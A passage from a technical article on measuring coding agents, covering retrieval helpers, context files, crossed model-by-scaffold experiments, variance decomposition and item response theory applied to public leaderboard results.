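One possible explanation is that the agents couldn't run the repository's tests to check ideas they got from the extra code. The researchers tested this on 183 tasks, with and without the package and with and without the ability to run tests. With tests available, the package changed the resolve rate by −0.3 points. This effect was 1.6 points lower than the effect without tests, and the data rule out a positive interaction of more than about 3 points.

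In a related experiment, the retriever's measured value depended heavily on the control. The agents had to list up to ten functions that needed changing, but they usually named only one or two. Filling the empty places with the retriever's ranking raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy by 15 points. Filling them instead with functions the agent had already looked at during its run produced more than half of that gain, so the retriever added only 6.5 points over this control. For Qwen3.8-27B, the retriever added 1.6 points of a 14-point gain.

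### CodeScaleBench

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, found the same pattern on much larger codebases. Her benchmark, CodeScaleBench, has 370 tasks based on 46 repositories, among them Chromium, with about 35 million lines. In one arm, the agent had the code on its own disk and used ordinary file tools. In the other, it reached the same code through a retrieval server. Each task ran in both arms:

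| Measure | File tools | Retrieval server |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the first ten results that were relevant | 0.095 | 0.313 |
| Share of the needed items found in the first ten results | 0.120 | 0.272 |
| Share of tasks with at least one needed file found | 0.33 | 0.56 |

Relevance more than tripled and recall more than doubled, but the average score for the finished work, called the reward, rose by only 0.035 (95 percent interval: 0.013 to 0.058).

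Jarmak warns that this interval is probably too narrow. The calculation treats the 370 differences as independent, but many tasks share a repository, and the tasks also belong to 20 groups of similar tasks. If the server suits one repository well, all of that repository's tasks benefit, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated tasks.

A standard correction shows how much this could matter. With *m* tasks per repository and a correlation *ρ* between their results, the variance of the average grows by the factor

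1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is about 8. A correlation of 0.05 would widen the interval to between 0.009 and 0.061. At 0.2, the lower end would reach zero, and the experiment would no longer establish any gain. Jarmak doesn't report the correlation, and the 20 groups could widen the interval further.

### Where better retrieval gets lost

Jarmak divides the path from the repository to the patch into five stages, and a failure at any of them can cancel an improvement at another:

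| Stage | Condition | A failure in the Django task |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The index contains the code | The index leaves out `backends.py` |
| Retrieval | The query returns it | A search for "login query" misses `authenticate()` |
| Placement | It ranks high enough to reach the prompt | `backends.py` is twelfth and the scaffold keeps ten files |
| Sufficiency | The text includes enough to act on | The model gets the function's first line without its body |
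| Use | The model applies it correctly | The model checks the username but forgets the password |

The CodeScaleBench measures mostly describe retrieval and placement. The server found at least one needed file in an extra 23 percent of tasks. If the whole 0.035 gain in average reward came from those tasks, their reward rose by an average of 0.035 / 0.23, or about 0.15 per task. The rest of the possible gain was lost after retrieval, perhaps because one needed file was not enough or because the model had the right code and still wrote a wrong patch.

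A retrieval helper can score well at the file level and still miss lines the model needs. In the tasks where Qin and Xie marked the relevant lines, the median marked passage had 27 lines and made up 4.7 percent of its file. When Li and colleagues had an agent report where to edit, it named 75 percent of the right files but only 48 percent of the right lines.

A helper can also succeed at every stage and add nothing if the agent would have found the code anyway. Qin and Xie compared the files that Codex, running GPT-5.4, found by itself to the top 20 results of a combined retriever. Both found a correct file in 65 percent of tasks, only the agent did in 8 percent, and neither did in 11 percent. In the remaining 16 percent, the retriever could supply a correct file that the agent had missed.

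Much of the code that a helper supplies may be unnecessary. Yang, Dong and colleagues found that an agent working without their package never displayed 80 percent of the code in it, and located another 7 percent within three commands. The reduction in searching with the package was related to the remaining 13 percent, which the agent would otherwise have had to search longer for.

An average effect near zero may also combine gains on some tasks with losses on others. In another of their experiments, a 9-billion-parameter model searched first and passed one to five locations, with a short note, to a larger model. In 57 percent of runs, its suggestions included a function that the reference patch edits. On the 25 tasks where they didn't, the larger model edited the right function 12 percentage points less often than it did without help. This result is exploratory and covers few tasks, but it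 is a reason to report a helper's effect when its search fails.

Finally, the agent has to call the helper. Jarmak describes a run of 41 turns in which the agent never used the search tool under test, so both arms had in effect received the same treatment. If an agent uses a tool on 60 percent of tasks, and the tool adds 5 points on those tasks, the measured gain across all tasks is 3 points. Jarmak removes tasks where the agent didn't use the tool, by a rule fixed before anyone sees the results. That works for testing a tool with one model, but in a comparison of models it could leave each model with different tasks. The evaluator should then keep the full set and report how often each model used the tool.

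### McNemar's test on three versions of the oracle

Sam-Bodden removed search from the experiment and varied only the form in which the model received the right code. The study used 70 of the 71 Verified tasks whose reference patch edits more than one file, excluding one whose reference patch failed its own tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote each patch in a single response, with retries only if an edit couldn't be applied.

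| Context | Average length (tokens) | Resolved, of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole files that the reference patch edits | 25,426 | 19 |
| The edited parts in full, the rest as an outline | 8,629 | 23 |
| The edited parts only | 6,876 | 25 |

Before collecting data, Sam-Bodden had predicted that the outline, which lists the other classes and functions without their code, would help. The arm with the outline solved two fewer tasks than the arm without it. McNemar's test shows how much weight such a difference can bear, starting from the results for each task:

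| | Solved with outline | Not solved with outline |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without outline | 19 | 6 |
| Not solved without outline | 4 | 41 |

As in the summariser example, only the tasks that one arm solved and the other didn't count, and here they split 6 to 4. If the outline makes no difference, that split is like the result of ten coin tosses. With *b* and *c* for the two counts, the exact two-sided p-value is

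*p* = 2 × P(*X* ≤ the smaller of *b* and *c*)

where *X* is the number of heads in *b* + *c* tosses. The chance of four or fewer heads in ten tosses is 386/1024, so *p* = 0.75. A gap at least this large would appear in three out of four experiments even if the outline had no effect.

Whole files and the edited parts alone gave different results on eight tasks, and the shorter context did better on seven of them. The chance of at most one head in eight tosses of a fair coin is 9/256, which gives a two-sided *p* = 0.07. Comparing only the totals, 19 and 25, as if they came from different tasks would give a p-value of about 0.27. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes the variation between easy and hard tasks.

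However, the 7 to 1 split may also arise because showing a model only the edited parts reveals where to edit, which a model given whole files has to work out. Sam-Bodden points out this difference and doesn't claim that shorter context is better in itself.

### How often identical runs disagree

Sam-Bodden later repeated the arm that had only the edited parts, using the same prompts and a temperature (the setting that controls randomness) of zero. The repeat resolved 23 tasks instead of 25. Four tasks went from solved to unsolved and two went the other way, so about 9 percent of the outcomes flipped between runs with the same setup. The outline arm had also resolved 23 tasks, so the two-task gap between the arms disappeared.

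The flip rate sets a minimum on the noise in any comparison of single runs. If a share *d* of *N* tasks flips, and each flip is equally likely to go either way, the difference between two identical runs has a 95 percent margin of

1.96 × √(*d* / *N*)

With *d* = 0.09, this is 1.96 × √(0.09 / 500) = 0.026, or 2.6 points, on the 500 tasks of Verified. On 70 tasks, it is 7 points. A helper that appears to add 2 points in one run on Verified may therefore have added nothing.

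Two arms that really differ usually disagree on more tasks than two identical runs do. The arms with and without the outline disagreed on 14 percent of tasks, which raises the margin on 70 tasks to almost 9 points. The 9 percent disagreement rate for identical runs is also uncertain, because it is based on six flips. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 4 to 17 percent, so the margin on 500 tasks could range from 1.8 to 3.7 points.

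Agents that work in many steps probably vary more than a model that writes one response, since a small early difference changes everything the model reads afterwards. Jarmak cites a study by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus of 60,000 agent runs on Verified tasks. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation of a single run's resolve rate was more than 1.5 points. The difference between two such runs therefore has a margin of error of at least 4.2 points.

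Repeated runs reduce this noise. In one of Jarmak's tests, one configuration led another by 0.054, mostly because of a single task on which it scored 0.3 higher. After three runs of each, the lead was 0.0035 and the difference on that task was zero.

### Context files and equivalence bounds

Many repositories contain a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in which developers describe the project and its rules for coding agents. It's a simple kind of helper, since a person selects the information in advance. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested these files on real changes to three Python projects, using Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. The agents worked without the file, with the whole file in the prompt, or with a set of pages they could consult when they wanted. Each attempted every task three times in each condition, for 288 scored runs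 in total:

| Condition | Claude Code, 15 tasks | Codex, 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Pages on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the files have no effect, because a small experiment can miss a large effect. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out effects beyond a chosen size. The evaluator picks a bound, say 10 points, and declares the conditions equivalent if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −10 and +10. Khatri could rule out any difference of 10 points or more for Claude Code and of 15 points or more for Codex.

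Khatri calls these bounds descriptive because 15 to 17 tasks are too few to reliably claim equivalence. In simulations, the design detected a true effect of 30 points only 57 percent of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take about 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri also writes that more repeats barely help, but in the simulations, going from three repeats to ten raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13 to 58 percent.

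The comparison doesn't control for length or content. For two of the three projects, the on-demand pages came from an automatically generated wiki, which was about 10 times as long as the file for one project and about 18 times as long for the other. The last two rows of the table therefore don't compare two ways of delivering the same text. Still, even this much more material didn't raise the scores, which makes a large hidden benefit from the file less likely.

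As in the experiments with retrieved code, the files changed how the agents worked more than they changed the results. One project's file includes a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran that suite 3.7 times per task without the file, 2.4 times with it and 1.7 times with the pages. Khatri also examined several attempts that had failed only a few tests and traced the failures to mistakes in design or implementation, which in Jarmak's terms are failures of use. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that agents with context files ran more tests and read more files, but that the files' repository overviews did not effectively guide them to the code that needed changing.

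Most tasks in Khatri's study couldn't have shown a benefit, because the agent solved them every time or never. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, six had mixed results for one agent but not the other. A helper can therefore seem to benefit one model more than another just because the tasks happen to be at the edge of that model's ability. An evaluator who tests each helper with each model can reduce this problem by screening tasks with every model in separate runs and keeping those that are borderline for at least one model, so that all the models face the same tasks.

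## Crossing models with scaffolds in a controlled experiment

The two-by-two test of helpers also works for whole scaffolds. In a crossed design, the evaluator runs every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. Most leaderboards lack some of these combinations, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the scaffold. The crossed results show how far apart the models score in each scaffold and whether changing the scaffold helps some models more than others.

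For *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 Verified tasks, twice per cell, with at most 50 steps per run. They built the scaffolds as a ladder:

- Minimal adds every step to the prompt, passes on raw tool errors and never retries a failed tool.
- Improved summarises older steps and uses BM25 to bring back the five most relevant ones. It also has shorter tool descriptions and retries failed tools.
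- Full adds a self-check after each step, a detector for repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier checkpoint.

| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Average | 53.2% | 58.0% | 63.2% | 58.1% |

Moving from Minimal to Improved changes retrieval, summaries, tool descriptions and retries at once, so the grid can't show how much of the 4.8-point average gain comes from searching old steps.

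### Splitting the scores

Each score in such a grid is the sum of four parts:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction

The model effect is the model's average minus the overall average, and the scaffold effect is the scaffold's average minus the overall average. The interaction is what remains. For Kimi K2.6 in Improved, the sum is

59.0 = 58.111 − 0.944 − 0.111 + 1.944

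Kimi has the lowest average of the three models, but in Improved it scores almost 2 points more than the averages predict.

To compare the parts over the whole grid, the evaluator squares each effect and adds up the squares for all nine cells. Each model effect and each scaffold effect occurs in three cells:

Model: 3 × (0.056² + 0.889² + 0.944²) = 5.1

Scaffold: 3 × (4.944² + 0.111² + 5.056²) = 150.1

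Interaction: the sum of the nine squared interactions = 16.3

The model accounts for 3 percent of the total sum of squares for the nine scores, the scaffold for 88 percent and their interaction for 9 percent.

### The Binding Constraint Thesis

Zhang and colleagues use the grid to support their Binding Constraint Thesis. HV(M) is the variance of one model's scores across scaffolds, and MV(H) is the variance of different models' scores in one scaffold. The thesis is that HV is often at least as large as MV when comparable frontier models work on long tasks. If so, leaderboards that name only the model attribute gains from the scaffold to the model.

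Zhang and colleagues support their thesis by treating the scaffold as the controller in a feedback loop. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the scaffold determines how soon information about a mistake reaches the model and whether the relevant code is still in its context. The logs fit this account. In Minimal, the model often ran out of steps or lost track of earlier findings, while the checks in Full caught patches that fixed the target test but broke others. But they go too far in calling recovery a property of the scaffold alone, because a model can itself recover from a poor summary by reopening the file.

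In their grid, HV averages 18.48 over the three models and MV averages 2.37 over the three scaffolds, a ratio of 7.8. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang and colleagues prove that both averages contain the interaction. With nine cells,

average HV = (scaffold + interaction) / 9 = (150.1 + 16.3) / 9 = 18.5

average MV = (model + interaction) / 9 = (5.1 + 16.3) / 9 = 2.4

The interaction between model and scaffold appears in both parts of the ratio, because a scaffold that suits one model changes that model's scores across scaffolds and the gaps between models within a scaffold. In this experiment, the interaction makes up three quarters of the average MV, and without it the ratio would be almost 30. A larger interaction pulls the ratio towards 1, so a ratio near 1 could mean that models and scaffolds matter equally or that their interaction is larger than the effect of either. The three sums of squares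 distinguish these cases.

### How the choice of models and scaffolds sets the ratio

Zhang and colleagues chose the three models because a public coding leaderboard had them within a point of each other, at 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6. Models this close leave little variance for MV to measure. Adding a fourth model that scored 20 points below the average of the other three in every scaffold would lower the ratio from 7.8 to 0.23, even though changing the scaffold would move scores by as much as before.

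The same thing happens in real data. Wang and colleagues ran five open models in five scaffolds on medical tasks, three times each. On questions about long patient histories, the ratio was 0.64 for all five models and 1.45 for the three in their main results. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58 percent of the variance, the scaffold and the interaction between model and scaffold for 12 percent each, and differences between repeated runs for 18 percent.

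The results also depend on which scaffolds are in the grid. Minimal, by design, lacks the error handling that programmers would expect in a finished product. If the grid contained only Improved and Full, the ratio would be 3.3, and the split would be 4 percent model, 71 percent scaffold and 25 percent interaction.

Zhang and colleagues don't claim that 7.8 is universal, and they have a good reason to restrict the thesis to comparable models. Rankings matter most when models are close, since few people need a leaderboard to choose between a strong model and a weak one. But the restriction also makes the thesis hard to refute. They write that a crossed experiment with more model variance than scaffold variance would falsify it, yet a defender could always answer that the large model variance proves the models weren't comparable. They acknowledge that "comparable" has no firm definition, and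 that the leaderboards used to judge comparability have scaffolds of their own.

### Six ranking reversals

A ranking reversal occurs when two models switch order from one scaffold to another. For example, GPT-5.4 leads GLM-5.1 by 2 points in Improved but trails it by 2 in Full. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals in nine comparisons, which cover three pairs of models across three pairs of scaffolds.

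Six reversals is the most that three models and three scaffolds can produce. If one model leads in the first scaffold and the other in the second, the third scaffold has to agree with one of them, so each pair of models can produce at most two reversals. If the three models were equally good and their order in each scaffold were random, all six reversals would still appear in 17 of 36 equally likely outcomes, or almost half the time.

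The gaps between models within a scaffold are only 0.5 to 5 points, small enough for chance to matter even though comparing models on the same tasks reduces the error. With 100 tasks, each cell has a standard error of about 5 points, or 3.5 if the second run counts as fully independent evidence.

The appendix gives the two runs separately. The ratio is 8.7 in the first run and 6.8 in the second, and no cell differs by more than one point. At the 9 percent flip rate that Sam-Bodden found for identical runs, two runs of 100 tasks would typically differ by more, about 3 points. Yet even one-point changes altered the number of reversals. The first run has three strict reversals and two ties, while the second has six strict reversals.

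The two runs also share the same 100 tasks, so their agreement can't show whether the interaction would appear on other tasks. A three-by-three grid has four independent interaction values, so an error of 2 points per cell would by itself produce an interaction sum of about 4 × 2² = 16, almost exactly what the grid shows. The evidence for the scaffold effect is stronger, since Full scored 10 points higher than Minimal on average and every model improved at both steps of the ladder.

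### Larger and smaller grids

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger grid of three models and seven general-purpose agent scaffolds, such as OpenClaw. The benchmark has 350 GitHub issues in eight groups of programming languages, and each model-scaffold pair attempted every issue three times. Every pair had the same task prompt, starting code, network block, one-hour limit and method of collecting the patch. Each scaffold kept its own system prompt, tools, memory and stopping rule, because the experiment compared these.

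| Scaffold | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 81.7% | 73.1% | 62.8% |
| OpenClaw | 79.8% | 71.2% | 60.9% |
| nanobot | 79.6% | 68.7% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 76.5% | 69.1% | 56.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 76.1% | 69.7% | 58.3% |
| GenericAgent | 71.5% | 62.9% | 38.5% |

The table omits Meta-Harness, a version of GenericAgent that the researchers had tuned automatically on the same 350 tasks.

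The models rank in the same order in all six scaffolds, but the gaps between them depend on the scaffold. DeepSeek leads Qwen by 18 points in ZeroClaw and by 33 in GenericAgent.

Part of a scaffold's effect can come from how evaluators connect it to the benchmark. When Zheng and colleagues had GLM 5.1 write its patches as text in OpenClaw, it resolved 19.3 percent of the tasks, because formatting errors kept 69 percent of the patches from applying. When the model edited the files directly and the test program extracted the patches, it resolved 71.2 percent.

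*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* has a much smaller grid, with one run of 50 command-line tasks in each cell:

| | Goose | OpenCode | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 38% | 46% | 46% |

The largest gap between scaffolds is 8 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 18. This gap amounts to four tasks, and in four of the six cells the paper's breakdown of failures lists one or two fewer solved tasks than the pass rates imply. The pass rates are therefore compatible with no scaffold effect.

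The scaffolds may not have counted the same tokens, so the 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task is less certain than it looks. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* uses each scaffold's own total. For Qwen in Goose, 28,142 tokens per solved task comes to about 13,500 per attempted task, or 750 for each of its 18 turns. The text that a scaffold resends on every turn normally takes thousands of tokens, so Goose's total probably leaves much of it out, and the true difference may be far smaller than 40-fold.

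*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge et al., 2026) gives the strongest support for a large scaffold effect among finished products. In its 72 tasks, agents program the rules of computer games. Three of the models were run in Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, and all three did best in Claude Code. Even OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol solved 41.7 percent of the tasks there and 34.7 percent in OpenAI's own Codex. That is a difference of five tasks, and each combination of model and scaffold was run only once.

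Dan and colleagues found the opposite on the 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. They ran GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode, and attributed 2.65 percent of the variance to the model, 0.29 percent to the scaffold and 0.36 percent to the interaction between them. These shares are much smaller than the 88 percent above because the total also includes differences between tasks (31.7 percent) and residual variation in single runs (65 percent). Excluding those two sources, the model accounts for 80 percent of the variance, the scaffold for 9 percent and the interaction for 11 percent.

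The published scores allow the same calculation for every grid. A gap is the difference between the highest and lowest average:

| Source | Tasks, runs per cell | Gap between models | Gap between scaffolds | Model, scaffold, interaction | HV / MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 100, 2 | 1.8 points | 10.0 points | 3%, 88%, 9% | 7.8 |
| Che and colleagues | 72, 1 | 8.8 points | 12.0 points | 27%, 63%, 10% | 2.0 |
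| *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* | 50, 1 | 6.0 points | 5.0 points | 54%, 34%, 12% | 0.7 |
| Zheng and colleagues, six scaffolds | 350, 3 | 22.6 points | 14.9 points | 75%, 19%, 6% | 0.3 |
| Dan and colleagues | 642, 1 | 8.5 points | 3.0 points | 80%, 9%, 11% | 0.2 |

The scaffolds that Zheng and colleagues tested differ by more points than those on the ladder from Minimal to Full, yet they account for 19 percent of the variance instead of 88 because the models tested with them differ much more. A variance share therefore can't be applied to another set of models. The gap in points is more useful for estimating how far a change of scaffold could move a score.

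### Comparisons that leave cells empty

A full grid requires many runs, so some studies run only part of one. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) tested agents on a set of security exercises. It first ran GPT-5 in Codex, OpenCode and Pi with the same budget, interface and scoring rule. It then ran GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in Codex, the best of the three scaffolds. It also compared Codex with published specialised systems, using the closest model available for each.

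This design measures the scaffold's effect for one model and the model's effect in one scaffold, using five cells instead of nine. It can't measure the interaction between model and scaffold, because the newer models never ran in OpenCode or Pi. One of those scaffolds might suit GPT-5.5 better than Codex does. Choosing the best scaffold and reporting its score from the same runs also favours whichever scaffold scored well by chance. The advice to run a plain scaffold with the same model before crediting a specialised one is sound, and requires only one extra cell.

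*DeltaScience* (2026) has a similar gap because it compares one scaffold change with a few model changes. Moving the model HY4 from one scaffold to another raised its score by 11.0 points (95 percent interval, 6.7 to 15.4), while switching models changed the score by 5 to 6 points. With a different selection of scaffolds and models, the model changes could have the larger effect.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in both Terminus-2 and its developer's own scaffold. The range of the model effects was 5.2 times that of the scaffold effects, but the models varied widely, from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6. They ran no Claude model in Codex and no GPT model in Claude Code, so the study can't show how well one developer's scaffold suits another's model.

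### The smallest design worth running

The two-by-two minimum that Zhang and colleagues recommend keeps the tasks, environment, grading, model settings and stopping rules constant. Four cells from Dan and colleagues show what such a design can reveal:

| | Pi | OpenCode | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 points |
| Inkling | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 points |

The interaction contrast is 5.8 points. Changing the scaffold altered the result on 23 tasks for Kimi and 84 for Inkling. If these changes are independent, the contrast has a 95 percent margin of

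1.96 × √(23 + 84) / 642 = 0.032

or about 3 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With 100 tasks and the same rates of change, the margin would be 8 points and the result would be inconclusive. These four cells also come from a grid of nine and contain its largest scaffold gap, which exaggerates the contrast. An evaluator should choose the models and scaffolds before seeing any scores.

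The comparison also depends on whether improvement is measured in percentage points or as the share of failures removed. OpenCode helped Inkling by far more points than Kimi, but Kimi failed only 4.0 percent of the tasks in Pi and had little room to improve. The share of failures removed was similar, at 47 percent for Inkling and 43 percent for Kimi. Using tasks of medium difficulty avoids most of this ambiguity.

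Two scaffolds can show that a ranking fails to carry over, but they are weak evidence that it holds generally. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, give a formula for the value of adding tasks or scaffolds. Reliability is the share of variance in the models' average scores that comes from lasting differences between the models. With *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds,

reliability = *V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(model × task)/*t* + *V*(model × scaffold)/*s* + *V*(rest)/(*ts*)]

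Adding tasks shrinks every error term except the one for the interaction between model and scaffold. If that interaction varies as much as the models do, reliability can't exceed 0.50 with one scaffold, 0.67 with two, or 0.75 with three, however many tasks the evaluator adds.

Two models in two scaffolds on 500 to 600 tasks is therefore a sensible minimum, and a third scaffold is the next thing to add. Both scaffolds should be ones people would use. The four cells above took 2,568 runs, which would cost about $7,400 at the $2.90 per task that Dan and colleagues report for their Claude Code runs. Cheaper models cut this greatly, and Zhang and colleagues list $216 for their whole grid.

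Along with a Harness Card for each scaffold and token counts made in the same way for all of them, an evaluator should publish:

- every cell's score and the result of every task, so that others can run paired tests
- the interaction contrast with its interval, in points and as a change in the failure rate
- the share of runs that reached a limit, hit a setup fault or ended without a usable patch

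Researchers should report the rate of unusable output separately because such output can account for most of a scaffold's effect. On two kinds of medical task, Wang and colleagues found that the share of runs ending with an answer differed by up to 54 points between scaffolds, but on the questions that every scaffold answered, scores mostly differed by only 2 to 6 points.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend reporting the number of reversals and partial eta squared, which is the interaction sum of squares divided by the total of the interaction and error sums of squares. Partial eta squared can be misleading, as their own grid shows. Across both runs, the interaction sum is 32.6 and the error sum is 3.0, so partial eta squared is 0.92. This suggests an enormous interaction, but the value is that high only because the two runs agreed so closely, and it doesn't account for the choice of tasks.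 Similarly, a reversal is good evidence only if each model's lead in its better scaffold is larger than chance would explain.

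## Separating model and scaffold in public leaderboard data

Crossed experiments can take thousands of runs, but public leaderboards already have results from hundreds of agents. The SWE-bench team publishes which tasks each submitted run solved, so researchers can use this data to try to estimate how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. Several of these attempts use item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing.

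### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory describes the chance that a test taker answers a question correctly. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, that chance depends only on the test taker's ability θ and the question's difficulty *b*:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − θ))

For a coding benchmark, each run of an agent is a test taker and each task is a question. The difference θ − *b* is in logits, and it equals ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds of success. Plotted against ability, the formula gives an S-shaped logistic curve, which is steepest where ability equals difficulty:

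| θ − *b*, in logits | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving the task | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

If a better scaffold adds one logit to a model's ability, the model's chance of solving a task rises from 50 to 73 percent on a task of medium difficulty, but only from 88 to 95 percent on an easier one. A benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. If their difficulties are centered on the model's original ability with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, the extra logit raises the resolve rate from 50 to about 67 percent.

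The Rasch model assumes that every task separates strong runs from weak ones equally sharply. Bulut also fitted a version without this assumption to the SWE-bench Verified results. That version fit the data better, but the two sets of ability estimates correlated at .995, so the Rasch model is adequate for comparing runs.

### Three parts of a run's ability

To separate the model from the scaffold, Bulut writes each run's ability as a sum:

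θ = μ + γ + δ

The model effect μ is the same in every scaffold, and the scaffold effect γ is the same for every model. The pair effect δ is whatever remains, including any special fit between the model and scaffold, chance variation between runs, and differences not shown in their names, such as the scaffold's version. If the model effect is 1.2 logits, the scaffold effect is 0.4 and the pair effect is −0.3, the run's ability is their sum, 1.3. On a task with a difficulty of 0.3, its chance of success is 73 percent.

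The method treats the effects in each group as draws from a normal distribution centered on zero and estimates each group's variance. In 166 runs submitted between October 2023 and September 2026, the estimated variance was 1.66 for models, 1.19 for scaffolds and 0.29 for model-scaffold pairs, or 53, 38 and 9 percent of their sum.

A few bad records can distort these estimates. Bulut removed two runs whose task files contradicted their reported scores. One was a Gemini 3 Pro run with a reported score of 69.6 percent, but its task file marked every task as unsolved. Keeping both runs would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67.

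### When the prior decides the split

On SWE-bench Verified, 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. For 34 of them, the submitter didn't disclose the model, so Bulut had to count each as a separate model. If one of the 93 ran in a scaffold that no other model used, its effect on the score is fully confounded with the scaffold's.

The calculation still gives an answer, because the assumed normal distributions act as a prior. They divide the 2 logits in proportion to the variances, which gives about 1.06 to the model, 0.76 to the scaffold and 0.18 to the pair. They would divide any other isolated run's ability in the same proportions, whatever its scaffold.

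To estimate the variances, researchers need some runs that use the same model with different scaffolds, and others that use the same scaffold with different models. Hardy and colleagues show that the runs don't have to cover every combination of model and scaffold. Enough models and scaffolds must be shared to link the runs, and even a linked set can be too sparse for precise estimates.

### The connected core

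Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on a smaller set of runs, the connected core. To find it, Bulut removed every run whose model appears in only one scaffold or whose scaffold has only one model. Removing a run can make another run meet these criteria, so Bulut repeated the step until no such runs remained. This left 35 runs, with 10 models and 10 scaffolds.

| Runs included | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
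|---|---|---|---|
| All 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| 109 with a single disclosed model | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| Connected core, 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |

The core has so few models and scaffolds that its shares are imprecise. The 95 percent intervals run from 54 to 93 percent for the model, 2 to 39 percent for the scaffold and 2 to 14 percent for the pair. The scaffold's interval includes the original 38 percent.

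The scaffold share falls to 14 percent in the core mainly because the estimated differences between models are larger there, not because the scaffolds are more similar. The model variance is 5.11 in the core instead of 1.66, while the scaffold variance is 0.85 instead of 1.19. If the model variance had stayed at 1.66, the scaffold share would have fallen only to 30 percent, so the larger model variance accounts for about two thirds of the fall.

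### Terminal-Bench 2.0

The public results for Terminal-Bench 2.0 are better suited to this analysis because more than half of the models were run in several scaffolds, and most runs attempted each of the 89 tasks five times. Across 143 runs, Bulut attributed 88 percent of the variance to the model (interval 82 to 93), 8 percent to the scaffold (4 to 14) and 4 percent to the specific pairing of model and scaffold (2 to 6). In the benchmark's connected core, with 98 runs, the shares were 91, 5 and 4 percent.

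A share of 8 percent can still mean a difference of many points. The scaffold variance of 0.22 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.47 logits, so two scaffolds chosen at random differ by about 0.53 logits on average. A difference of that size would raise the chance of success on a task from 50 to 63 percent.

Many of the models had also run in the reference scaffold, Terminus 2. To check the model effects directly, Bulut estimated them without any Terminus 2 runs and compared them with the models' abilities in Terminus 2. The correlation was .95 across the 25 models with both measures.

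This is strong evidence that the method can distinguish models that are far apart, but it could still rank close models in the wrong order. If these 25 models vary as much as the models in the full data, a correlation of .95 leaves a typical error of about half a logit, or 12 percentage points on a task with even odds of success.

### Predicting pairs that nobody has run

If the effects are real, they should predict how a model will perform in a scaffold it hasn't used. Bulut tested this by hiding some runs and estimating their resolve rates from the rest. On SWE-bench Verified, the average error was 7.4 points for 36 runs whose model and scaffold had each appeared in other runs, but never together. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it was 4.1 points for 102 runs whose model and scaffold had both appeared in other runs. When only one of the two had appeared in other runs, the error was about 11 points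 on both benchmarks.

However, the scaffold effect added little to these predictions. Using only the average score of the same model's other runs gave errors of 7.2 and 4.9 points, so knowing the scaffold didn't help on SWE-bench Verified and reduced the error by less than a point on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

The method also underestimated the uncertainty for repeated submissions of the same model-scaffold pair. Its average error was only 4.6 points, but its 95 percent intervals contained the true ability just 58 percent of the time. Two runs with the same model and scaffold names can therefore differ by much more than the limited number of tasks would explain.

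### Do scaffold effects simply add?

Two earlier analyses of the public data appear to reach opposite conclusions about the pair effect. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) sets it to zero, so that a run's ability is μ + γ, and reports that the two parts combine additively. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the better of two scaffolds can depend on the model.

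Ge and colleagues judged their method by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. On SWE-bench Verified, summing the model and scaffold abilities gave an AUC of .939. A version that let sensitivity to scaffolds vary by model did no better.

AUC is a weak test of additivity, though. When Ge and colleagues used only the larger of the two abilities instead of their sum, AUC fell only to .937. Much of the AUC comes from knowing which tasks are hard. In addition, two of their four benchmarks used one scaffold for every model, so those results couldn't reveal an interaction between model and scaffold.

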